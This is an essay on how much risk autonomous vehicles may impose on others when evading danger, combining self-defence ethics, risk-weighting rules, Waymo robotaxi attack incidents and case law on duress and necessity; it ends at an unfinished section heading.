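# Proportionality limits on the harm autonomous machines may cause when they evade danger

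## Evasive action, risk to others and the meaning of proportionality

Evasive action is a fast manoeuvre that an autonomous machine selects itself to escape a collision, an attack or another danger. Examples include a self-driving car swerving around a fallen ladder, a delivery robot backing away from a kick, a drone diving beneath a helicopter, and an unmanned army truck accelerating out of an ambush. Any of these manoeuvres can injure someone the original danger did not threaten. A proportionality limit is a rule about how much of that risk the machine may create to escape. Engineers can build the limit into the software that chooses the machine's path, or an operator can include it in the machine's operating rules.

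Philosophers know this problem from the ethics of self-defence, and lawyers from criminal law and the law of armed conflict. Engineers meet it in motion planning, the part of a vehicle's software that computes where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. These groups use the word "proportionate" for different comparisons, so they can seem to agree when they don't.

### The people an escape can injure

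Suppose a man swings a hammer at the window of a self-driving car. A woman has stopped on the crossing in front of it, and a cyclist is riding past on the left. The man is an attacker because he deliberately creates the danger. The woman is an obstructor because she blocks the escape route but did not create the danger. The cyclist is a bystander, who neither causes the danger nor blocks the way, but the car may hit him if it pulls out. The escape is meant to protect the passengers, although a violent manoeuvre can injure them too.

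The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out the standard account, on which an attacker is liable to defensive harm. This means he has no right against it in the circumstances, no complaint afterwards and no claim to compensation. A bystander keeps her right, and if someone overrides it for a greater good, she can still ask for compensation.

Most people intuitively treat the innocent obstructor like a bystander, but it is hard to explain why. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a person can lose the right not to be harmed simply by being about to violate the victim's right, even if that person is neither at fault nor acting. If someone who maliciously blocks the way out of a fire is liable to be harmed because of where he is standing, then an innocent person in the same spot should be liable too, a conclusion Thomson rejects.

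Much of the danger on roads comes from people who fit none of these labels, such as a driver who skids or a child who runs after a ball. Philosophers disagree about them too. Jeff McMahan holds that a careful driver who faultlessly loses control of her car is liable to defensive harm, because she chose an activity she knew to be risky. Jonathan Quong holds that she is not, because prudent driving benefits people generally and nobody has a right that others refrain from it. Software cannot settle this disagreement, and it usually lacks the relevant facts. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) concedes that a pedestrian who runs into the street out of carelessness differs morally from one running for his life, and that an algorithm has limited information. Where sensors cannot distinguish an attacker from an obstructor,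 the cautious design gives both the protection due to a bystander.

### Harm and risk

Harm means injury to people, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Damage to property goes into a separate account. Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the harm it would do. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, write this for a planned path *u* as

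R(u) = p(u) · H(u)

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* the harm if it happens. Both depend on the path. A one-in-five chance of a crash with a harm of 0.8 gives a risk of 0.16.

Multiplying probability by harm loses information. A 1 per cent chance of the worst injury, rated 1, and the certainty of an injury rated 0.01 both give a risk of 0.01, yet few people would regard one death among a hundred people as equivalent to a bruise for each of them. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore keep the probability and the harm separate, so that a planner can also assess the worst possible outcome by itself.

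The harm figure is less precise than its decimal places imply. A car can estimate the difference in speed, the angle of impact and the type of road user it might hit, which indicates their likely mass and vulnerability. It lacks information on how many people are in the other vehicle and whether they are wearing seat belts. The 2021 paper also avoids ranking death against lifelong disability, and it leaves out age, which the German ethics code for automated driving bars as a basis for decisions.

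Any proportionality limit depends mostly on two further quantities. Imposed risk is the risk that the evasive action creates for people the original danger did not threaten. Averted risk is the amount by which the action reduces the risk to the people in danger.

A car can estimate its own risk more fully than a cyclist's. It can add up its own possible collisions with everyone nearby, but for the cyclist it can compute only the risk of a collision with the car itself. Geisslinger and colleagues call this an information asymmetry, and their 2021 model treats the cyclist's other risks as independent of what the car does. So if the car swerves and forces the cyclist into the path of a lorry, the model leaves out the risk that the lorry hits the cyclist. The researchers suggest dividing the car's own risk by the number of collisions considered, and they leave a fuller treatment to later research.

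*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes a related criticism, that recent planners assess risk only from the automated vehicle's own perspective. Its planner can also assess risk from the perspectives of other road users, which generally gives a different result. The vehicle drives conservatively when other people would find its planned movements hard to predict. This matters for evasion because a sudden swerve is very hard to predict.

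### Necessity, excess and the empty machine

Debates about machines that evade danger often treat three questions as one: whether the action was necessary, whether the harm it caused was excessive, and whether the machine's survival matters at all when nobody is aboard.

The necessity requirement permits a harmful action only if no less harmful one would have averted the danger. If a victim can stop a murderer by killing him or by breaking his arm, killing him fails the requirement. The comparison covers only available options, and plausibly only those the defender has evidence of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a hidden trapdoor does not make force unnecessary if the victim has no reason to suspect it exists. By the same reasoning, a gap in traffic that a vehicle's sensors could not detect was not an available escape.

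Necessity is harder to judge when outcomes are uncertain. If killing the attacker gives the victim a 0.9 chance of survival and breaking his arm gives 0.1, killing looks necessary. If breaking his arm gives 0.7, killing looks much less necessary, though nobody has a formula for where the judgement changes. Road emergencies tend to involve a similar choice between a mild manoeuvre that helps somewhat and a violent one that helps more.

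Proportionality requires that the harm risked to others not be excessive relative to the harm averted. A necessary action can still be disproportionate. If the only way to stop a slap is to kill the attacker, the killing is necessary but obviously wrong.

How much harm is excessive depends on who bears it. Suppose Victor defends himself against Andy with a grenade that will also injure Billy, a bystander. McMahan calls the test for Andy narrow proportionality, and it may well allow Victor to inflict more harm on Andy than Andy threatened. The test for Billy is wide proportionality. The good that Victor achieves must considerably exceed the harm to Billy, because Billy still has his right not to be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to a "substantial disparity" between the harm and the good. A machine that only minimises total harm therefore does not apply a proportionality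 limit in this sense, since it would injure a bystander for any net gain.

Some philosophers loosen the limit for people who are saving themselves. Quong, for example, thinks a person may give extra weight to her own life even against someone who is not liable to be harmed. This permission probably does not apply to a car, because the car has no life to favour. Whether the permission can pass from one person to another is an open question, and it is even more doubtful that it can pass from a passenger to a manufacturer.

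If nobody is aboard and nobody else is in danger, the averted risk is zero, because the harm scale counts only people. Any appreciable imposed risk is then excessive. Some laws, however, also give weight to property. CJAD's *Necessity*, a page in a University of Nottingham legal database, reproduces two examples. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code includes property among the interests that a person may protect at the expense of another interest. Article 31 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, extends the defence for war crimes to protecting property that is essential to a military mission. The owner of an empty truck could therefore make an argument under the German provision, but he would have to show that the truck substantially outweighs somebody's bodily safety, which is hard to imagine. His case is better if the wreck itself would injure people,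 as a burning tanker might, but the averted risk is then the risk to those people and still excludes the tanker's value.

The law attaches the idea of proportionality to three different settings.

Necessity and duress are criminal law defences for a person who commits what would otherwise be an offence to escape a danger or a threat. Under section 34, the interest the person protects must substantially outweigh the one they damage.

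Self-defence covers force against an unlawful attack. According to CJAD's page *Self-defence*, section 32 of the German code requires only that the defensive action be necessary, and its wording includes no weighing of interests. The Rome Statute adds a comparison by requiring the response to be proportionate to the degree of danger.

In armed conflict, proportionality is a comparison between the civilian harm and the military advantage that a commander expects from an attack. The rule forbids only excessive civilian harm, so it can permit civilian deaths in an attack on a bridge, for example, even if the attack isn't needed to save anyone from immediate danger.

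### Four ways to encode a limit

A hard constraint rules out an action regardless of its benefits. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are constraints of this kind, with avoiding injury to humans first, obedience second, and the robot's own protection last. Such constraints are easy to explain after an accident. Geisslinger and colleagues object in the 2021 paper that fixed rules don't account for probabilities, so a car may do something dangerous to comply with them, and that programmers would need to foresee every unusual case.

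A literal ban on endangering bystanders would also forbid driving altogether, because every moving car carries some risk of hitting somebody. Engineers therefore have to read "no risk" as "negligible risk", which turns the ban into a very low limit on risk.

A risk cap is the maximum risk that an action may carry and still be permissible. Geisslinger and colleagues include one in their 2022 planner. In their example, a car stays behind some cyclists because overtaking would exceed the cap. They argue that speed limits and minimum distances already work as implicit caps. However, their cap no longer applies when no option satisfies it, which is likely in an emergency. During evasive action, the fallback rule used in its place may therefore matter more than the cap.

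A required ratio permits an action only if the risk it averts is at least some multiple of the risk it imposes. This rule comes closest to the philosophers' "substantial disparity" and to the German requirement that one interest substantially outweigh another. Neither specifies the multiple, so an engineer who wants to use the rule has to choose one.

A cost function gives every option a score, usually a weighted sum, and the software takes the option with the lowest score. Risk to bystanders is one term in that sum, and its weight sets the limit on how much risk the machine may impose on them. The method handles small differences in risk well. However, a large enough reduction in one term can offset an increase in another, and driving planners normally include terms for travel time and comfort. Geisslinger and colleagues address this by dropping those two terms once no acceptable path remains.

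### Brake or swerve: an invented example

A car with one occupant rounds a bend and comes upon a stationary lorry in its lane. The only bystander is a pedestrian standing on the verge. The car can brake in a straight line, swerve partly or swerve fully. All the figures are invented, and the averted risk is the reduction in the occupant's risk compared with braking in a straight line.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to occupant | Risk to bystander | Total | Averted risk | Averted ÷ imposed |
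|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Partial swerve | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| Full swerve | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.5 |

Each of the three rules selects a different manoeuvre given the same facts. If the software minimises the total, it selects the full swerve, at 0.07. If it may not endanger bystanders, it can only brake. If it requires a ratio of at least three to one, it can't choose the full swerve (2.5), but it can choose the partial swerve (4.5) or braking, which puts no bystander at risk. It selects the partial swerve because that has the lower total.

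A risk cap can produce any of these results, depending on where the designers set it. With a cap of 0.03 on the bystander's risk, the car makes the partial swerve. The cap takes no account of what is at stake for the occupant, though. It would forbid the full swerve even if braking carried a risk of 0.9, in which case the full swerve would avert almost fifteen times the risk it imposed. (With a crowd on the verge, the designers would also have to decide whether the cap applies to each person or to the sum.)

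The ratio test and the cost function agree at three to one but not at two to one, so they are not the same rule. If the bystander's risk counts three times in the sum, braking scores 0.16, the partial swerve 0.13 and the full swerve 0.19. At two to one, the full swerve passes the ratio test, and the car takes it because it has the lowest total risk. With a weight of two in the cost function, the scores are 0.16, 0.11 and 0.13, so the car takes the partial swerve instead. Going from the partial to the full swerve averts another 0.06 and imposes another 0.04, a ratio of only 1.5. This lower ratio makes the full swerve score worse in the cost function, while the ratio test averages it with the higher ratio of the partial swerve.

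The ratio also depends on the baseline. Suppose that doing nothing would leave the occupant with a risk of 0.40. Against that baseline, the full swerve averts 0.39 while imposing 0.06, a ratio of 6.5, which passes the three-to-one test. Braking seems the right baseline here, because the benefit of the swerve should not include danger that a harmless alternative would have removed anyway. Using it builds the necessity requirement into the proportionality calculation. A designer who picks a more favorable baseline can adopt a ratio that looks strict but forbids very little.

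If the car has no occupant, the totals become 0, 0.02 and 0.06, and every rule selects braking. But if the cost function also adds 0.03 for a wrecked vehicle, and either swerve would save the vehicle, the partial swerve wins with a total of 0.02, against 0.03 for braking. The car would then put a pedestrian at risk to save itself, even though no one had written a rule that vehicles matter more than people.

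### Why designers make the choice

A car's computer has time to do this arithmetic but not to work out whether the required ratio should be two or three, so somebody must set the ratio beforehand.

Geisslinger and colleagues contrast algorithms, which can select a path within a fraction of a second, with human drivers, who panic and act on instinct. Under section 33 of the German code, which CJAD also reproduces, a person who exceeds the limits of self-defence out of confusion, fear or terror is not criminally liable. A company could hardly rely on this excuse for a planner it had spent years developing.

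The designers are also choosing for many emergencies at once. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, observe that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, accidents become unavoidable. Suppose a fleet meets the invented bend 10,000 times, and harm is measured in units of the worst possible injury. Braking leads to an expected 1,600 units of harm, all to occupants. The partial swerve leads to 700 for occupants and 200 for bystanders, and the full swerve to 100 for occupants and 600 for bystanders. The chances are small for a single car, but across the fleet the company can use them to forecast which group will be hurt more. Programming the car always to brake does not avoid the choice, because it puts all the risk on the occupants.

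Design decisions also determine which options a machine has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who could stop an attacker with a Taser but destroys it, leaving himself only a gun. He seems to violate the necessity requirement when he shoots, and plausibly also if he left the Taser at home that morning knowing that an attack was likely. A manufacturer that omits the partial swerve from its planner, or fits weak brakes, is in a similar position when the car later has no mild option left. This argument weakens as the mild option becomes more expensive to keep, so it does not oblige anyone to fit every conceivable safety device. Jonas Haeg distinguishes necessity that takes past decisions into account from necessity that ignores them. He thinks that a bad earlier decision makes the later harm harder to justify but does not always make it wrong.

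Scholars disagree about who should decide, before any emergency, how a machine weighs its user's safety against other people's. Some have proposed an "ethical knob" that lets each user choose a setting between altruist and egoist. Others argue that one mandatory setting would serve society better.

Surveys could inform how a self-driving car should weigh its occupant against people outside it. Krügel and Uhl had 1,807 people in Germany position a self-driving car between two other road users, on the assumption that any collision would kill everyone involved. The respondents moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though the middle of the lane minimised the chance of a crash. They did so to about the same degree whether the self-driving car was empty or they imagined themselves inside it. Earlier surveys, in which people faced certain death instead of a small risk,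 found less altruism. However, the respondents' choice was hypothetical and had no consequences for them. It also measured how they weigh one group of outsiders against another, so it does not give a ratio between a car's occupant and a pedestrian on the verge.

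## Robotaxis that stay still while passengers are threatened

Robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stop when a person stands close to them. This protects pedestrians in ordinary traffic, but since 2024 people in San Francisco have used it to hold cars in place and threaten the passengers, who may not take the wheel and cannot order the car forward. Unlike swerving, which can shift danger from a car's occupants to other people, staying still imposes almost no risk on anyone outside, but it leaves the occupants in as much danger as before.

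### Incidents from 2024 to 2026

Attacks on driverless cars in the city began earlier. According to Fortune (2025), a man with a hatchet chased several taxis belonging to Cruise, a rival company, sometimes with passengers inside. On 10 February 2024 a crowd in Chinatown burned a Waymo, which was empty according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*. Driving through that crowd would have endangered people to protect only a machine, so the decision to stay still is hard to fault.

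Griffith, in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, describes a man who in 2024 tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car, effectively disabling it with its passengers inside. In another video from that year, three women scream while vandals spray-paint their taxi.

In late September 2024 a man stood in front of a Waymo at a red light on Mission Street, left, and came back with a friend. They demanded the phone number of the passenger, Amina V., who repeatedly asked them to move. She told KQED that it lasted a few minutes, while the car displayed a message that help would come shortly. The car remained stalled after the men left. It drove on after she pressed the support button and an agent asked if she was all right.

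The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* describes two more cases. In October a man tried to get into a Waymo at a red light, knocked on the window and briefly showed what looked like a knife. He walked away before the passenger, Elliot, had time to call anyone. In November a car full of young men followed a Waymo carrying Stephanie and her sister, honking and shouting at them. This Waymo kept moving but was leading the men to Stephanie's home, and she didn't know how to change its route. The men gave up about a minute before she arrived.

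The attack on Doug Fulop in January 2026 was longer and more violent. He was riding home with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming. According to Griffith, the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. He also tried the locked doors, so running seemed unsafe. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Support staff said they would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, onlookers who had begun cheering the man on distracted him. He moved away from the car, and it drove off. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

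On 9 May 2026, two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at Pierce and Lombard streets. One grabbed the bumper and the car stayed still, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. While the men smashed windows and climbed on top, remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes. Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered, and he could not sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy and said he had feared for his life.

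### Waymo's answers

Waymo's public responses have mostly stressed how rarely this happens. A spokeswoman told Griffith that the attack on Fulop was a "rare occurrence", that support staff had stayed on the phone throughout, and that the technology can improve road safety. All of this could be true and Waymo could still use a different rule for the few cars that are attacked. Support staff gave Fulop the only reason that bears on the rule itself, which was that locked doors would keep him safe, but what happened to Watson's windscreen is evidence against relying on locked doors.

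An event that is rare for any one passenger can also happen regularly across a fleet. In October 2024 Waymo told KQED that it was providing about 100,000 rides a week in three cities. At that rate, something that happens on one ride in a million would happen about five times a year, often enough for a company to plan for it.

The policy does not seem to have changed after Fulop's story appeared. Watson got the same answer four months after the attack on Fulop, and Barmann wrote in July that Waymo had not done much to address the problem. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo's advice that threatened riders call 911 through the app, which also alerts support, or speak to support from the car's screen. Waymo's general guidance for riders whose car has stopped in the road is to stay inside with their seatbelts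 on and contact support.

On 3 February 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven operators of automated vehicles about remote assistance. Waymo replied that its remote staff advise the driving software but do not steer or drive the car. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 of them are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars.

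### The rule as a hard constraint

A rule against moving while a person is close is a hard constraint. The real software must be more elaborate, since a car that stopped for everyone nearby could never pass people waiting at a bus stop. In these incidents, though, the cars seem to have responded to the position of the person outside and not to the danger to the people inside. Amina V.'s car stayed still for men who wanted a phone number, and Fulop's did the same for a man who was threatening to kill him. Fulop's car left when his attacker moved away, and presumably would have done so even if the man had only gone to get a weapon.

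The best argument for such a rule is that cars misread people. A man banging on the window may be an attacker, a police officer, or someone who has seen a child crawl under the car. On 20 November 2026 an empty Waymo in Phoenix inched forward after police tape fell in front of it, and an officer stepped into its path and signalled it to stop. The car stopped, according to the company's account in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. A car programmed to push past people more readily might have kept going. Children make the problem worse, because nobody can expect a four-year-old beside the bumper to realise that the car is about to leave.

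Whether a robotaxi may pull away depends heavily on how likely it is that the attack is real. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real attacker puts each of three passengers at a risk of 0.02. Pulling away slowly would halve that risk, averting 0.03 in total, but would impose a risk of 0.004 on the person outside. If the attack is certain, the ratio of averted to imposed risk is 7.5. If the attack is real only with probability *p*, the averted risk falls to 0.03*p* while the imposed risk stays at 0.004, so the manoeuvre passes a three-to-one test only when *p* is at least 0.4. Since a real attacker is liable to some harm anyway, this test mainly protects people the car has misjudged.

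A car acting within a second or two of a knock on the window may well be below that threshold. Waymo is much less likely to have still been below it in the fifth minute of the attack on Fulop, when three passengers were describing the attack over the phone. Staff can also see through the car's cameras, as Amina V.'s support agent said they had done. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* that a call-centre worker would probably need longer to understand the situation than the rider has. That is true of Elliot's knife incident, but it does not explain why Watson had to wait ten minutes.

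The record of injuries gives the rule some support. When the knife video appeared in 2024, Gazetteer SF could find no report of a robotaxi passenger being violently assaulted or robbed. In another incident, women who got out of a Waymo while men were jumping on it were locked out, which was arguably worse than staying inside. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it and tried the doors. According to SFist, he said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, partly because a driver might have panicked and made him hand over his phone or wallet. But a handful of cases without serious injury cannot show that the risk was small. Fulop thought his attacker would eventually have broken through by hammering on a single window.

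### Exploiting a car that always yields

Anyone who knows that a car will always stop for them can hold it in place. Cyclists in Golden Gate Park demonstrated this when they laughed and wove in front of a Waymo carrying a Washington Post reporter.

Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) analyses the underlying problem as a game of chicken at a crossing. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver risks that the driver is drunk, distracted or angry. An automated car is reliably cautious, so the pedestrian can step out without that risk. Millard-Ball sees a benefit in this because it could make city streets friendlier to pedestrians, although it would also slow the cars down.

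In a simple version, a person blocks the car if the gain exceeds *q* · *H*, where *q* is the probability that the car fails to stop and *H* is the harm of being hit. A prankster who rates the fun at 0.001 and the harm at 0.5 will not block the car if *q* is above 0.002, or one in 500. If *q* is zero, any amusement is enough for the prankster to block it.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox et al., 2018) uses a related model, in which two road users approach each other in steps and each can slow down. In this model, a vehicle known always to yield loses its bargaining power, so it needs a credible penalty for people who refuse to give way. That penalty has to be something other than a collision, because programming a fleet to hit one person in 500 would be monstrous, and it would also hit people who had merely stumbled or frozen and could not be deterred.

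Prosecution is the obvious way to deter attackers, because the cars record everything around them. San Francisco police arrested one man, who faced a felony vandalism charge after four documented attacks on Waymos. However, Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack on him. Barmann reports that the police classified the attack only as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Waymo also declined to give Stephanie video that she hoped would show her pursuers' number plate. The company says that it responds to lawful requests from investigators and takes legal action when appropriate. But if it wants the threat of prosecution to deter attackers as a human driver's unpredictability did, it can't leave passengers to seek charges without the footage.

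### Options between staying still and driving at someone

A robotaxi whose passengers are threatened has several alternatives to sitting still that are milder than driving through an attacker. Because they carry very little risk, they come first under the necessity requirement.

Sounding the horn is the least harmful option, since it can hardly injure anyone. It might startle an attacker or attract help, and it would let an innocent person know that the car is trying to leave. It might also enrage an attacker, so it would not always be wise, but that is a poor reason for denying Watson a horn for ten minutes.

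Rerouting would have helped Stephanie most. Riders can change the destination or ask to pull over, but Waymo told The Washington Post that support staff cannot change the specific route a car takes. A button that sent a followed car to a police station or a busy street would add almost no risk for anyone, but it wouldn't help a car that somebody had already blocked.

Reversing can help a blocked car if the road behind is clear. The Phoenix car backed up and took another route after the officer contacted support, although no one was attacking it. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego reversed through a lowered crossing barrier to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. Damaging a barrier to get out of a train's way is easy to defend if nobody is standing behind it. Reversing is riskier when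 a man is clinging to the bumper or standing on the roof, as happened to Watson's car, because he may fall under a wheel. Two attackers can also block the car in both directions by standing at opposite ends.

Creeping forward is the option closest to what a frightened human driver might do. Waymo told Senator Markey that some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph for a short distance to leave a traffic lane. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, this had never happened outside training. Two miles an hour (about 0.9 metres a second) is slower than walking pace, so an attacker can keep up. Creeping might still get the car past someone making little effort to block it, or bring it closer to witnesses. But even at that speed, a heavy car can crush a foot, and someone who falls in front of it may be unable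 to get up in time.

Any of these movements could require a remote human's approval. Koopman suggests a highly skilled team of crisis specialists with full driving control in emergencies, but he warns that the industry isn't ready to say who would then be responsible. A small team could deal with isolated attacks, but a night like 4 July 2026, when Waymos appeared to stall en masse on a road in the Presidio, might overwhelm it just as crowds were growing rowdy. Full remote control would also give hackers an attractive target. An approval limited to reversing, or to moving at 2 mph, would be less useful to passengers but much less dangerous if misused.

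I would give the passenger control of the horn and rerouting, let the car reverse by itself into a clear road, and allow only a trained human to move it slowly towards people.

### What a human driver could lawfully do

Griffith remarks that a taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker. Whether the law allows that depends on what the driver does to the people around the car, and on whether the act is justified or only excused. A justified act is permissible in the circumstances, so other people may help with it. An excused act remains wrong, but the person is not legally to blame, usually because of the pressure they were under.

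Two English cases closely resemble the robotaxi incidents, although they would not bind a court in California. In *R v Willer* (1986), a gang of youths threatened Willer and his passengers, and he escaped by driving slowly over the pavement of a shopping precinct. Prosecutors charged him with reckless driving. The trial judge ruled out a defence of necessity, and Willer pleaded guilty. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because a jury should have been allowed to consider whether he had driven under duress.

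In *R v Conway* (1988), two plain-clothes police officers approached a car whose passenger had recently escaped a shooting. The passenger shouted at Conway to drive off, and the way he did so led to a conviction for reckless driving. Conway said he had taken the officers for attackers. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury had not had the chance to consider "duress of circumstances", but it limited the defence to drivers who, viewed objectively, act to avoid a threat of death or serious injury.

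Both judgments concern the manner of driving and leave the verdict to a jury. Neither holds that a driver may run people over to escape. *Conway* can be used to argue both for and against letting robotaxis flee. It shows that the law can allow a defence to a driver who flees people he fears, and that such a driver can easily mistake the police for killers.

The usual test for duress of circumstances comes from *R v Martin* (1989), a case about a disqualified driver whose wife threatened suicide unless he drove. The jury asks whether the defendant acted because he reasonably believed, with good cause, that death or serious injury would otherwise result, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness who shared his characteristics would have done the same. The response must also be reasonable and proportionate. Duress has not been a defence to murder since *R v Howe* (1987).

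Force against an attacker falls under self-defence instead. In English law, the force must be reasonable in the circumstances as the defendant honestly believed them to be, and courts allow for people being unable to weigh their response precisely in the moment. The Court of Appeal accepted in *R v Riddell* (2017) that self-defence can in principle be a defence to dangerous driving.

Under these tests, a human driver in Fulop's position would have had a good argument for pulling away slowly, even at some risk to the man threatening to kill the passengers. The argument would have been much weaker in Amina V.'s case. Two men demanding a phone number are frightening, but unless they threaten serious violence, a driver cannot rely on duress of circumstances, and driving into them would be disproportionate. The Waymo did not push forward, and the law would probably have required the same of a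 human driver.

### Whether the defences can cover code

A human driver decides how to respond during the attack, while a robotaxi company makes that decision months earlier. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Filippo Santoni de Sio (2017) asks which parts of the Anglo-American law of necessity still apply when the decision is made in advance.

1. People disagree about moral theory, but the law already contains principles for emergencies that they can reason from together. Designers should therefore start with the law.
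2. The law separates justifications from excuses. A programmer is not acting under the pressure of an emergency, so a program needs a justification.
3. The law prohibits intentional killing outside self-defence, even to save a greater number. The standard authority is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him.
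4. Some goods have no common measure. Sacrificing property to save a life is easy to justify, but it does not follow that a program may add and subtract lives in the same way.
5. Obligations, responsibility, rights and authority also affect who may suffer harm. A program that looks only at the size of the harm leaves these out.

The argument supports letting a besieged robotaxi break a barrier to save a passenger, and counts against letting it run down an uninvolved pedestrian. It also allows for treating Watson's attackers differently from passers-by, because the attackers were responsible for the danger.

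Geoff Keeling (2018) replies in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* that this does not produce the consensus Santoni de Sio wants. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, have reason to reject a ban on killing one person to save several, so the third and fifth steps reopen the dispute about moral theory. Keeling proposes a narrower reading of necessity based on Pareto efficiency. An option is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If someone will die whatever the car does, and one manoeuvre would save somebody else, utilitarians, contractualists and deontologists can all accept that manoeuvre.

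Keeling calls the Pareto test a partial answer, and the robotaxi cases show its limits. Reversing into an empty street makes the passengers safer and nobody less safe, so everyone can agree to it. Driving forward while an attacker holds the bumper makes him worse off than if the car stayed put, so the test does not approve it, however dangerous he is. The designers still face the disagreement that Keeling was trying to avoid.

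Ivó Coca-Vila (2018), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, accepts that the parties' legal positions have to settle such conflicts. He rejects always favouring the occupant. He also rejects minimising total harm, because it disregards who has a right to what. His approach draws on the continental theory of justification, which distinguishes defending against the source of a danger from shifting the danger onto an uninvolved person. An attacker must tolerate considerable defensive harm, while an uninvolved person owes strangers only limited sacrifices, which do not include her life. This gives a designer much more guidance about Watson's car than the Pareto test does, but the car must first distinguish attackers from uninvolved people.

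The company cannot rely on an excuse based on the pressure of the moment. The *Martin* test requires the defendant to have acted because of the threat, and an engineer writing a planner in an office has not. The objective parts of the test are easier to apply to a robotaxi. A designer can make the car require evidence of a threat of death or serious injury, check for safer ways out, and limit its speed as it escapes. The law's allowance for a driver's terror does not transfer, and neither does the similar allowance in section 33 of the German code.

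A remote operator is a harder case because the operator, though also safe in an office, hears the passengers and has to decide during the attack. Duress of circumstances can cover a person who acts to protect someone else, so an operator who moved the car might have a defence that the company lacked. This is an argument for remote authorisation, though an uncomfortable one if it lets a company pass the legal risk to a call-centre employee. If the company has trained that employee to follow a script, the script needs its own justification.

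### Attackers, obstructors and bystanders

The hardest philosophical question is about people who merely stand in the way. Thomson describes killing an innocent obstructor to get past as riding roughshod over a bystander. Helen Frowe (2008), in *Threats, Bystanders and Obstructors*, argues that this misclassifies obstructors. Her test is whether the person's presence makes the victim worse off. On this test, a woman standing in front of a besieged car is an innocent threat because the passengers could escape if she weren't there, while a man watching from the pavement is a bystander because his absence wouldn't help them.

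Classifying the woman on the crossing as an innocent threat rather than a bystander does not establish that the car may hit her. Michael Otsuka argued in 1994 that killing an innocent threat is morally on a par with killing an innocent bystander, so on his view the classification makes no difference. McMahan's view has a similar consequence, because he bases liability on responsibility and she is not responsible for the passengers' danger. Quong gives people extra latitude to save themselves, but not by using what belongs to someone else, and a pedestrian on a crossing has a claim to the space she is standing in.

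Frowe's later book, *Defensive Killing* (2014), puts more weight on choice. It argues that a person becomes liable for a threat if she intentionally fails to take a reasonable opportunity to avoid posing it. This is more useful for robotaxis because it distinguishes someone who has frozen in fear from someone who understands that he is trapping the passengers and stays anyway.

Moving is easiest to defend in Watson's case. The man holding the bumper was both attacking the car and blocking it, and he could have let go. Pulling away slowly would have put him at risk, but by then he had made himself liable to some risk. This justifies getting away, but not accelerating at him after he has let go or hitting him harder than the escape requires.

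The men in front of Amina V.'s car could also have stepped aside, so they were hardly innocent obstructors. But their liability does not remove the need for proportionality, and a few minutes of harassment would not justify breaking somebody's leg. If a third person had been standing there, unaware of the harassment, only a much more serious danger to the passenger would have justified even a gentle push.

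In Elliot's case, the man with the knife was at the side window and the car was at a red light. If the way ahead was clear of pedestrians, driving off would have posed little risk to the attacker and more to anyone crossing the junction on a green light. Those people would have been bystanders, so the benefit to Elliot would have had to exceed the risk to them by a wide margin. A rule limited to people close to the car leaves out this risk, because the person endangered may be fifty metres away and approaching at speed.

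Frowe's condition about a reasonable opportunity gives the horn a second purpose. If the car sounds its horn, announces that it is about to move, waits several seconds and then creeps forward, most people in front of it have a fair chance to get out of the way. Someone who stays after that is more plausibly choosing to block it. This inference fails for a deaf person, a small child, or someone who has collapsed below the cameras' view, so the car would still have to stop before it touched anyone it could not confidently identify as an attacker.

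## German and European law on unavoidable harm

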